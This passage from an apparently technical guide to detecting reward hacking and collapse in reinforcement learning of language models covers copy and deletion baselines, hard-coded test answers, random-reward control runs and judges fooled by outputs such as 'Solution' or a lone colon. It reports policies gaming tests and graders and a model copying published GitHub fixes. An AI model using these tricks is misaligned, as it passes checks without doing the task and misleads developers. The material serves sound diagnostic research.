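| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 39% |

Reinforcement learning made Dr. Kernel-8B much better at both speedup thresholds. But 22.8 of the 37.2 points it gained at the lower threshold came from kernels with a speedup below 1.2x. Some of those may be real but small improvements, so the next step is to examine what the new kernels do.

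A *profiler*, a tool that records how long each part of a program takes, can show this. In the example with the simple sum, the new kernel took up 0.014% of the processor's running time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only that much. In a better solution, the new kernels took up 86.15%.

Liu and colleagues added this share to the reward and discarded most training samples in which it was low. Together, these changes substantially raised the number of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast. A high share isn't enough, because a very slow kernel also takes up most of the running time. The policy can still exploit this to some extent, although the team argues that the speedup part of the reward prevents it. A correct kernel earns 1 plus its speedup plus its share of the running time. A trivial edit that runs no faster than the reference earns about 2, while a kernel that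 does all the work at half the reference's speed earns about 2.5. Developers who use this reward should therefore check that correct but slow kernels aren't becoming more common.

Another good test is to compare outputs with a stronger reference program. PyTorch's automatic compiler, torch.compile, applies standard optimizations to any program, so it is a natural heuristic baseline. When the references were compiled, the share of Dr. Kernel-14B's outputs that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference fell from 25.6% to 1.9%, and GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. Most of their larger speedups on these tasks were therefore little or no better than what a fixed tool could achieve.

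### Baselines that copy or delete code

In code repair, an unchanged copy of the buggy program can get an excellent score on a metric that measures shared text. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of code benchmarks, includes this copying baseline for fixing bugs in Java functions. BLEU measures how many short runs of words an output shares with the reference, and accuracy is the share of outputs that match the reference exactly.

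| System | BLEU, short functions | Accuracy | BLEU, longer functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the buggy code | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On short functions, copying the buggy input unchanged scored higher on BLEU than every trained model, even though it fixed no bugs. Most of a buggy function is already correct, so a failed fix is usually further from the reference than the original function. Training a policy to maximize BLEU on this task would therefore strongly reward copying.

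The copy baseline is weaker when the task requires larger changes. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), models revise code in response to a reviewer's comments. Copying scored 58.75 BLEU on this task, while the best model scored 82.61.

Tests are a better measure than shared text, but a trivial program can pass weak tests too. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) showed this in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, which studied GenProg, a system that repaired programs by searching through random edits for one that passed the tests. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but some of the tests checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. When the tests checked the outputs properly, GenProg had passing patches for 18 defects, and correct patches for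 only 2 of those.

They then built Kali, which only removes functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly better than GenProg. They also found that 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches had the same effect as a single deletion. GenProg wasn't a trained policy, but its output matched a deletion heuristic's very closely. When the team reran GenProg with stronger tests on the defects it had patched incorrectly, GenProg found no patches.

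A deletion baseline is also useful before training. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) says Kali shouldn't be called a repair technique but is well suited to finding weak test suites. If deleting code makes a program pass, the tests probably don't check what the deleted code did. Someone should still read the patch, since deletion is sometimes the right fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from PHP in which Kali's patch had the same effect as the developers' own, which removed an entire conditional statement.

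### Measuring how much a program changed

The simplest check for copying is the *edit distance* between the input and output programs, which is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. An exact copy has a distance of zero. Adding comments or renaming variables increases the distance without changing what the program does, so comparing *syntax trees* is also useful, because they represent a program's structure without its comments and spacing. Giving variables standard names before the comparison prevents renaming from counting as a change.

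This invented example shows changes to the line `if count < limit:`.

| Change | Edit distance on this line | Parts of the syntax tree changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment `# faster` after a space | 9 | 0 | None |
| Rename `count` to `n` throughout | 4 | 0, with standard names | None |
| Replace `<` with `<=` | 1 | 1 | Could fix a bug |

Edit distance alone doesn't show whether a policy has collapsed, because a small edit can be the right repair and a copied program can be far from the original. In *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), a baseline passed every test by returning a correct program from the training data instead of repairing the one it was given. Its average edit distance was 37.5, compared with 10.8 for the dataset's own pairs of wrong and corrected programs.

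Developers can combine the syntax-tree comparison with the results of running each program. They sort the policy's outputs into programs with the same syntax tree as the input, changed programs that perform no better than the input, and changed programs that perform better, then sort the starting model's outputs the same way. If training mainly increases the number of unchanged programs, the policy is collapsing into copying. If it mainly increases the number of changed programs that perform no better, developers can look for a trivial edit that many of those programs share.

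Comparing outputs with the input won't detect copying from elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software engineering tasks, describes a frontier model that copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, so about a third of those successes had depended on access to the answers. The benchmark's developers turned off network access and removed the project history that agents could recover the fixes from. For policies trained on public code, it also makes sense to compare outputs with the most similar training solutions.

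### Comparing the best of many samples with a copy

Average reward can't always distinguish copying from a mixture of failures and successes. A policy that always copies averages a reward of 1, but so does one that fails 80% of the time and makes programs five times faster the rest of the time. If each policy is instead scored on its best of 16 attempts, the copying policy still scores 1, while the other has about a 97% chance of producing at least one program that is five times faster.

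A large k also helps put an upper bound on how often a policy succeeds. If none of 1,024 samples is faster than the original, the policy probably has less than a 0.3% chance of producing a faster program for that input. The starting model in Ramasubramanian and colleagues' experiment produced faster programs 2.1% of the time on average. Best-of-k is most informative alongside the pass rate. A best score of 1 suggests copying if nearly every output passes, but unsuccessful attempts at a faster program if most outputs fail.

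Timing errors can ruin this comparison, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If measured speedups vary with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of 1,024 identical copies will appear to run about 16% faster than the original. Ramasubramanian and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring time on a simulated processor, which gives the same result on every run. On real hardware, developers can time the best sample again, or run 1,024 copies of the input through the same procedure to find the score that copying gets.

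### Finding hard-coded answers

A policy can also pass tests by writing the expected answers into its program. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the tests check that the 3rd is 5, the 10th is 29 and the 25th is 97. A program that contains only those three pairs passes, using the same trick as a rule that lists each example by name.

Developers can look for hard-coded answers by searching the program for literal values that match the inputs and expected outputs in its tests. Small numbers such as 3 and 5 appear in ordinary code, so an input is much stronger evidence when it appears together with its expected output. Running the same search on correct human solutions shows how many false alarms to expect. The search misses answers written in another form, such as 100 − 3 instead of 97.

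New tests don't have this weakness. A test for the 12th prime, 37, exposes the program regardless of how it stores its answers. The tests must use values the policy didn't see during training, and someone has to know the correct outputs. In tasks that ask for a faster program, the original program supplies those outputs, so developers can generate as many tests as they like. For code repair, they usually need a trusted fix or someone to work out the answers.

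Some policies attack the software that runs the tests instead of solving the task, so the tests should run where the policy's code can't change them or their results.

Developers can test a verifier in advance by *fuzzing* it, or submitting many deliberately wrong outputs to see which ones it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* did this for simple Python tasks, using wrong programs that included hard-coded answers and code that only printed the expected text. An intentionally weak verifier accepted about 55% of them. Requiring the function to return the right value, instead of accepting printed text, reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

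The study also changed the wrong programs repeatedly, keeping those that the weak verifier accepted and a strict one rejected. After one round, all the new programs fooled the weak verifier, up from 53%. This process is much simpler than reinforcement learning, but it shows how quickly selection by a verifier can favor programs that exploit its faults. The strict verifier's perfect record is weaker evidence, because its checks covered the kinds of mistakes that the study had planted, and a real verifier may have faults that nobody thought to test for.

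### What happens when tests accept wrong programs

Many test suites accept wrong programs, even ones that weren't written to exploit the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public code benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then tested whether training on such tasks makes a policy worse.

The experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, with five seeds for each of two rewards. One reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same.

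Before training, Zhang sampled sixteen programs per task from the starting model, took those that passed the original tests, and measured what share of them failed the larger test set. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well on which tasks the original tests would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

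Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed the larger set and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of problems with the tests, such as invalid inputs or time limits.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did little harm to the policy. On new tasks, the policy trained with the original tests scored 0.20 points lower than the other, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval is below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance, which supports the claim that any loss was small. Wrong programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes.

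Wrong programs didn't take over here the way copying did in the code-speedup experiment. One likely reason is that copying works on every input, while each of these mistakes works on only one task. On the task with the most persistent mistakes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and none of the programs Zhang scanned showed signs of deliberate cheating, so there was no simple rule for training to reinforce. Correct and incorrect programs that passed also earned the same reward, so when both appeared in a group, nothing favored the incorrect ones. But in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed failed the larger set, so some training pushed toward programs that were probably wrong.

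Results were broadly similar for two other models. The tasks were short and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable policy might still find a trick that works across many tasks.

Stricter tests may reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in which agents fix real software. It counted an error only if it could reproduce the error by running code, for example by finding a valid alternative fix that the tests rejected. It concluded that the tests rejected valid fixes on 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Such errors lower the average reward for real solutions, which makes any trivial output that still passes relatively more rewarding.

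Using a language model to write the extra tests doesn't yet solve this problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a benchmark in which only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. Before adding a new test to the reward, developers can run it on several correct solutions written in different ways and on the copies, deletions and hard-coded answers it should catch.

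## Training control runs on random or empty rewards

A *control run* repeats the training without the information that the reward should carry, to test whether a policy's gain depended on that information. Stricter tests change what the reward measures, but they don't show this. If a model improves as much when it is rewarded at random as when it is rewarded for correct answers, its higher score is no evidence that it learned from the correct answers.

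### Choosing a control

| Control | What earns reward | What a matching gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Any output, with a fixed probability | The gain doesn't depend on which outputs the reward favors |
| Format-only reward | Any output in the required format, right or wrong | The policy mainly learned to put its answers where the grader looks |
| Heuristic-only reward | Any output that follows the suspected heuristic | Rewarding the heuristic is enough to produce the gain |
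| Supervised training on the heuristic's outputs | Nothing, because the model imitates a program that applies the heuristic | A model that has learned only the heuristic scores as well as the policy |

The length-only reward for chat answers was a heuristic-only control. The two logic runs that differed only in their verifier applied the same idea to one feature of a reward. For the last control in the table, developers who suspect lead-3 would fine-tune a copy of the starting model on articles paired with their first three sentences. The fine-tuned copy's outputs also help measure output match, because they include the small errors a language model makes when reproducing text.

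An *empty reward*, which gives every output the same score, is a check on the setup. GRPO can't learn from equal rewards, so the policy shouldn't change. If the evaluation score changes anyway, the cause is probably how the developers saved or evaluated the model.

### What to hold equal

The control and the real run should use the same starting model, training data, data order, number of steps, number of rollouts per input, learning rate, KL penalty and decoding settings. Each should also be repeated with several different seeds.

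A coin-flip reward can produce far more updates than the real reward. Suppose the starting model solves each problem 5% of the time and training draws eight rollouts per problem. All eight fail on 66% of the problems, and GRPO learns nothing from those because the rewards are identical. Fair coin flips give all eight rollouts the same reward less than 1% of the time, so the random run learns from almost every problem. Setting the coin's probability to 5% roughly removes this difference. Another option is to shuffle the real rewards among the rollouts for each problem. That hides which rollouts were right, although training still concentrates on problems with mixed results.

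Developers also have to choose checkpoints without looking at correct answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that independent random rewards carry no information about correctness, but the result covers the whole procedure only if developers also ignore correctness when selecting a checkpoint and deciding when to stop. Picking the random run's best checkpoint by its test score reintroduces that information.

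### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Shao, Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain in points | Share of the correct-answer gain |
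|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| Starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| A plausible incorrect answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any non-empty answer box | 13.8 | 47% |

Rewarding correct answers mattered more on newer problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, it had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

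Part of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers already contained code, which it could not run. It was right on 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that increase alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain.

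The team tested this with a heuristic-only control that rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, over 99% of answers used code. Accuracy rose by at least 15.0 points, the gain from making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". When the team instead rewarded the answer format only if "python" was absent, the gain from the format reward disappeared. Rewarding correct answers still helped under the same restriction, so it taught the model something besides using code more often.

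Writing code is a way of doing the task, so this isn't collapse into a heuristic. But developers who had run only the version that rewarded correct answers could easily have credited the whole gain to that reward.

### The dispute over the cause

The effect depends heavily on the starting model. Shao and colleagues tested eight more models, and spurious rewards rarely helped those outside the Qwen family. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer. A control therefore has to use the policy's own starting model, because a lack of improvement on Llama can't rule out the effect on Qwen.

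One explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a newer benchmark. When they trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

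Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement from random rewards to *clipping*, which limits how far one round of updates can raise the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argued that this favors what the model already tends to write, even when rewards are random. Without clipping, random rewards gave no robust improvement, though some seeds still did well by chance.

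Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but that this alone doesn't raise accuracy. They also reported that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of Qwen can't explain those gains. Their explanation is that an accurate model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce one.

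The size of the original gains is also in doubt because the reported starting score may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized evaluations of the same starting models. Most of the papers had understated the starting scores, which can result from poor prompts and answer extraction. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a re-evaluated score of 64.3%, instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, correct rewards gained 14.2 points and random rewards gained 6.5, so random rewards reproduced 46% of the gain from correct rewards, rather than 74%. The format-only run ended about a point below the untrained model.

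Other results support this criticism. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowers the starting model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the model gets without the template. Shao's team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training.

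In the most recent experiments, contamination and current accuracy don't seem to fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated grade-school math problems. At the end of general pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. At the first checkpoint of the next stage, which uses more task-focused data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The later checkpoint still gained more when the team trained both on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the difference.

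Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the training must have drawn out something the model could already do. They acknowledge that this could be as superficial as generating answers more reliably. A format-only run would help test that, since the instruction also specified how to write the final answer.

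*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the cause an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues say that random-reward gains on Qwen don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as diagnostic controls.

For planning a control, the variation between seeds may matter more than the cause of the gain. The 26.8-point average came from eight runs, and the four that reached 59% or more accounted for the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. If half of all random-reward runs improve greatly, a single control has a 50% chance of missing the effect, and three controls have a 12.5% chance of all missing it.

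### A random-reward run with the rule fixed in advance

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an August 2026 study of models that reason in Greek, used a random-reward run to decide which results to keep. The run started from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason in Greek through supervised fine-tuning. That model often omitted the requested answer line, sometimes gave its answer inside its reasoning, and usually didn't reason in English when told to do so for a Greek question.

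The researchers used GRPO without a KL penalty to train four copies of the model on the same 2,000 prompts, with the same data order, number of steps, seed and hardware. The first copy earned reward for correct answers, the right format and finishing within the token limit. The second also earned reward for reasoning in the language of the question. The third earned reward for all of these and for following instructions about language. The fourth received random rewards. Before training, the researchers committed to withdrawing any result that the random-reward copy matched.

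| Measure | Before | Random | Basic reward | Plus language | Plus instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line missing | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Answer given inside the reasoning | 3.53% | 3.61% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Reasons in English when told to | 44.8% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 45.9% | 53.9% |
| Reasons in Greek when told to | 83.7% | 83.8% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
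| Accuracy | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.0% |

The random reward reproduced about 9% of the basic reward's improvement on missing answer lines and none of its improvement on misplaced answers, so it did not invalidate either result. The copy trained to obey the English instruction did so 9.1 points more often after training. The researchers had required a rise of at least 15 points, to at least 60%, before calling this behavior trainable, so they reported only that it responds to reward. The habit of reasoning in Greek hardly changed under any reward.

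A random-reward run isn't enough by itself, because a difference in accuracy may come from the seed. All three informative rewards beat the random one by about 3 points, but changing only the seed had moved accuracy by 7.7 points in the study's earlier supervised runs, so the researchers claimed no gain in accuracy.

Each reward had only one seed, and in the supervised runs the missing-answer rate had varied from 3% to 41% between seeds. But all three informative rewards lowered the rate to similar levels from the same starting model, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. The flat result from the random reward is less certain, because random-reward runs varied so much on OLMo. The withdrawal rule also needs a numerical margin to define "matched", as any test of parity does.

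### What a control run can't show

If a random-reward run matches the policy's gain, the reward's content wasn't necessary for a gain of that size. The match doesn't show which behavior produced the gain. Shao and colleagues found the shift to Python only by reading and sorting the outputs.

The two policies may also have improved in different ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code stayed high under random rewards, but under correct rewards it rose at first and then declined as the model's answers without code became more accurate. So if a run with random rewards reproduces 74% of a gain, that doesn't prove that the real reward caused only the other 26%.

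A policy can also beat the random-reward control and still have collapsed, because training may favor the heuristic only when the heuristic earns reward. The code optimizer that returned its input is a likely example, since coin-flip rewards would have removed copying's advantage. If the random-reward run showed no improvement, that would be evidence that the real reward mattered, but the policy would still have learned to copy. A better control in that case would be a run that rewards only the heuristic, or supervised training on copies.

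### What a control costs

A control run takes about as much compute as the training it repeats. In the Greek study, each run took about 78 GPU-hours (39 hours on two GPUs), so three seeds of one control would take about 234 GPU-hours.

Some checks that take less compute should come first, such as trying better prompts on the starting model and scoring saved outputs with a second answer extractor. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) used a second extractor on four released 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on math. With extractors from public code, the average gain on multiple-choice tests in other subjects was 22.5 points. With an extractor that also recognized answers stated outside the answer box, it was 4.0. About 82% of the original gain therefore came from a change in where the models wrote their answers, or 77% when independent language models read the outputs. On a 32-billion-parameter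 model trained differently, almost none of the gain was due to format, so developers have to check their own policy.

A short control run is enough if it reproduces the gain, because a longer run wouldn't change the finding that the reward's content was unnecessary. If the score stays flat, the evidence is much weaker, since a gain may still appear later. Most of the rewards that Shao and colleagues tried raised scores within 50 steps, but random rewards took more than 100 steps to help the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. Developers should therefore train a random-reward control for as many steps as the policy before treating a flat score as evidence that the reward mattered. Format-only and heuristic-only runs can often be shorter, because the model may adopt the rewarded behavior almost at once, as it did with "python". There is little reason to continue these runs once nearly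 every output shows that behavior and the score has leveled off.

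## Watching for collapse during training

Control runs take a lot of compute, so it helps to catch a collapse during the first run. The training reward is a poor guide because it usually rises as a policy settles on a heuristic. Developers need several other measurements at every checkpoint.

### What to log at each checkpoint

Before training, developers set aside a few hundred inputs and run every heuristic baseline on them. At each checkpoint, they run the policy on the same inputs with the same sampling settings and save the outputs. If the inputs varied, an unusually easy or hard batch could look like a change in the policy.

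| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, plotted with each baseline's reward | The policy has stopped improving at a heuristic's score | Heuristics that nobody listed |
| Output length, and the share of outputs cut off at the limit | Answers are shrinking to a stub or filling with padding | Heuristics whose outputs have an ordinary length |
| Entropy | The policy gives nearly the same output every time | Varied outputs that ignore the input |
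| KL from the starting model | The outputs have changed suddenly | A heuristic that the starting model already used often |
| Output match with each heuristic | Which heuristic the policy is moving toward | Unlisted heuristics, and paraphrases of listed ones |
| Score under a stronger check | The outputs exploit a fault in the training grader | Faults that both checks share, and heuristics that really do earn the reward |

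Output match is the most direct of these measurements, and it takes almost no compute because a program can compare the saved outputs. If a summarizer's match with lead-3 rises from 5% to 20% to 60% over three checkpoints, the other curves need little interpretation. A reward that levels off at a baseline's score is also easy to interpret. For example, the code optimizers' average reward settled just under 1, which is the reward for copying. The other measurements matter because the policy may find a heuristic that isn't on the list.

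### When outputs get shorter

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each output against a reference answer. Outputs fell to fewer than 30 tokens while KL rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

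The team then tested several judges on such outputs, using a set of factual and commonsense questions. The judge from the collapsed run accepted the single word "Solution" 69.2% of the time and a lone colon 49.2% of the time. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 22.2% of the time, and Claude 4 accepted it 0.9%. With the collapsed run's judge, a policy that always wrote "Solution" would score higher on those questions than one that answered 60% of them correctly. Scoring a few constant outputs with the judge before training would have exposed the problem.

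Zhao and colleagues mostly fixed the problem by retraining a judge with 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a worked solution, labeled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version then accepted essentially none of the ten test phrases on these questions, but it still accepted a colon as a correct answer 2.9% of the time on another set.

A second case shows that shrinking output can be an early warning of collapse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. On one geometry problem, a rollout that gave only the boxed answer, 40, earned full reward because the verifier checked nothing else. Over 58 steps, the average output shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy declined later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on problems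 from the AMC, a mathematics competition.

This warning could not have come from the reward. The same paper reports 30 training runs, each on a single problem, with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The reward reached at least 0.98 in all 20 runs on easy and medium problems and in seven of the ten on hard problems. All 20 easy and medium runs raised the model's MATH-500 score above its starting 64.0%. The seven hard runs with high reward ended with scores from 48.0% to 71.4%, and three of them finished below the starting score.

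Shorter outputs can also be an improvement. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) rewarded models only for writing less. Each answer had to finish within about 4,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B's average output on a set of competition problems fell from 4,091.9 tokens to 3,072.7, and its accuracy rose from 1.25% to 42.9%.

The drop in unfinished answers explains most of the early rise in accuracy. The paper's percentages imply that the model finished 4 of 240 answers at the start, 3 of them correct, and 127 at the peak, 103 of them correct. It could already solve many of the problems but kept reaching the length limit before it finished. Continued training on the same reward then made its accuracy collapse.

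Length therefore needs to be interpreted alongside accuracy and the share of outputs that are cut off. It also helps to check what shorter answers leave out, since the medical policy's answers looked better supported as it cut them down to their safest claims. An increase in length is just as ambiguous, because it can come from the training formula as well as from useful detail or padding.

### What entropy and KL can show

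*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. For one token, it is −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token. Developers usually record its average over the tokens in an output. With natural logarithms, entropy is about 0.42 when two possible tokens have probabilities of 85% and 15%, and about 0.03 when they have probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%.

In the bug-fixing run whose outputs shrank to four tokens, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in thirty steps (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*). Verma had trained the policy on about 280 tasks using GRPO, rewarding it only when the tests passed, with no KL penalty and no other protection for entropy. The job kept running without an error, and the reward had been climbing before the collapse. A separate metric of the agent's strategies had shown a warning sign about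 15 steps earlier.

Low entropy does not always mean collapse. Verma stopped a different run, on math problems, because its entropy had dropped too far, then resumed it. Over the whole run, its score on held-out problems rose from 0.508 to 0.653. The book recommends continuing to train if entropy is low but the held-out score is rising and rollouts for the same input still earn different rewards. The policy is then probably becoming more confident in methods that work. Comparing its answers with the starting model's majority answers would show whether it has learned anything beyond that confidence.

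Entropy can also hold steady while the policy learns little. The sixth version of the bug-fixing run no longer collapsed. At step 146, entropy was about 0.30 and the outputs were still full length, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Verma had added partial rewards for activity such as running commands and producing edits, to give the policy something to learn from. The policy produced more edits and test runs without fixing more bugs. Logging each part of the reward separately helps catch this, as does comparing the policy with a baseline script that edits one file, runs the tests and stops.

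KL from the starting model is harder to use because it also rises in good runs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues) found that KL rose in much the same way whether or not a model was learning to exploit a leaked answer, and that output length didn't distinguish the two cases either. A sudden jump in KL, like the one in the "Solution" run, is a good reason to read some outputs. A small KL doesn't rule out collapse, since a policy can settle on one of the starting model's common habits without moving far from that model.

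### Rescoring the outputs with a stronger check

If a policy is exploiting its grader, the gap between the training reward and a better grader's scores should grow during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* while training Qwen2.5-7B on math problems. A rule-based verifier checked each answer first, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the verifier rejected. At each checkpoint, the team sampled 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers.

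With one of the small verifiers, the training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 training iterations. The training reward then jumped, but GPT-4o's score did not rise with it and fell steeply near the end. The policy was passing the verifier by outputting a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

The team had fine-tuned this verifier to be more accurate, and its accuracy did improve on a fixed test of ordinary answers. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its precision also rose. But misleading prefixes, such as a statement that the answer is correct, now fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Training with the original verifier showed no such divergence and produced a better policy. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable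 it will be during training.

Close agreement throughout a run doesn't prove that the verifier is sound either. When Huang and colleagues tested the version without fine-tuning directly, it accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time. They suggest that their policy was too weak to discover this. A verifier that gives a verdict without written reasoning accepted almost none of the trick answers, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

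The stronger check can also fail. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on 1,000 ordinary answers, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 28.9% of the time on one set of questions. The two papers also report different results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which accepted a colon about half the time in one but meaningless symbols only 0.4% of the time in the other. The papers used different questions and prompts, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the prompt made the judge much harder to fool. Developers should therefore test each judge with the exact prompt they plan to use.

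The change in the gap between the two graders' scores matters more than its size, because two graders rarely agree even before training. For example, rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so a stronger check may give a higher score from the start. Both graders should score the same outputs. If they disagree on 2% of 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most about 0.45 percentage points, so even a small change will be visible.

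### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term *template collapse* for reasoning that varies but doesn't depend on the input, and showed why entropy doesn't detect it.

Let X be the input and Z the reasoning that the policy writes. Three averages, each over inputs and the reasoning sampled for them, describe how the two are related:

- H(Z), the average of −log p(z), is the variety of the reasoning across all inputs.
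- H(Z|X), the average of −log p(z|x), is the variety of the reasoning for a given input.
- I(X;Z), the average of log [p(z|x) / p(z)], is the *mutual information*, or how much the reasoning reveals about which input it came from.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the third average equals the average of log p(z|x) minus the average of log p(z). That is −H(Z|X) + H(Z). Rearranging gives:

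H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Suppose there are four equally common inputs. A healthy policy has four equally likely reasoning texts for each input, and no text is shared between inputs, so there are sixteen in total. In bits, H(Z|X) is log₂ 4 = 2, H(Z) is log₂ 16 = 4, and the mutual information is their difference, 2. A collapsed policy has only four texts and picks one uniformly at random whatever the input. H(Z|X) is still 2, but H(Z) is also 2, so the mutual information is zero. The entropy that developers usually log corresponds to H(Z|X), which is the same for both policies.

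| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | Varied reasoning that fits the input | Template collapse |
| Low entropy | One line of reasoning per input | The same text for every input |

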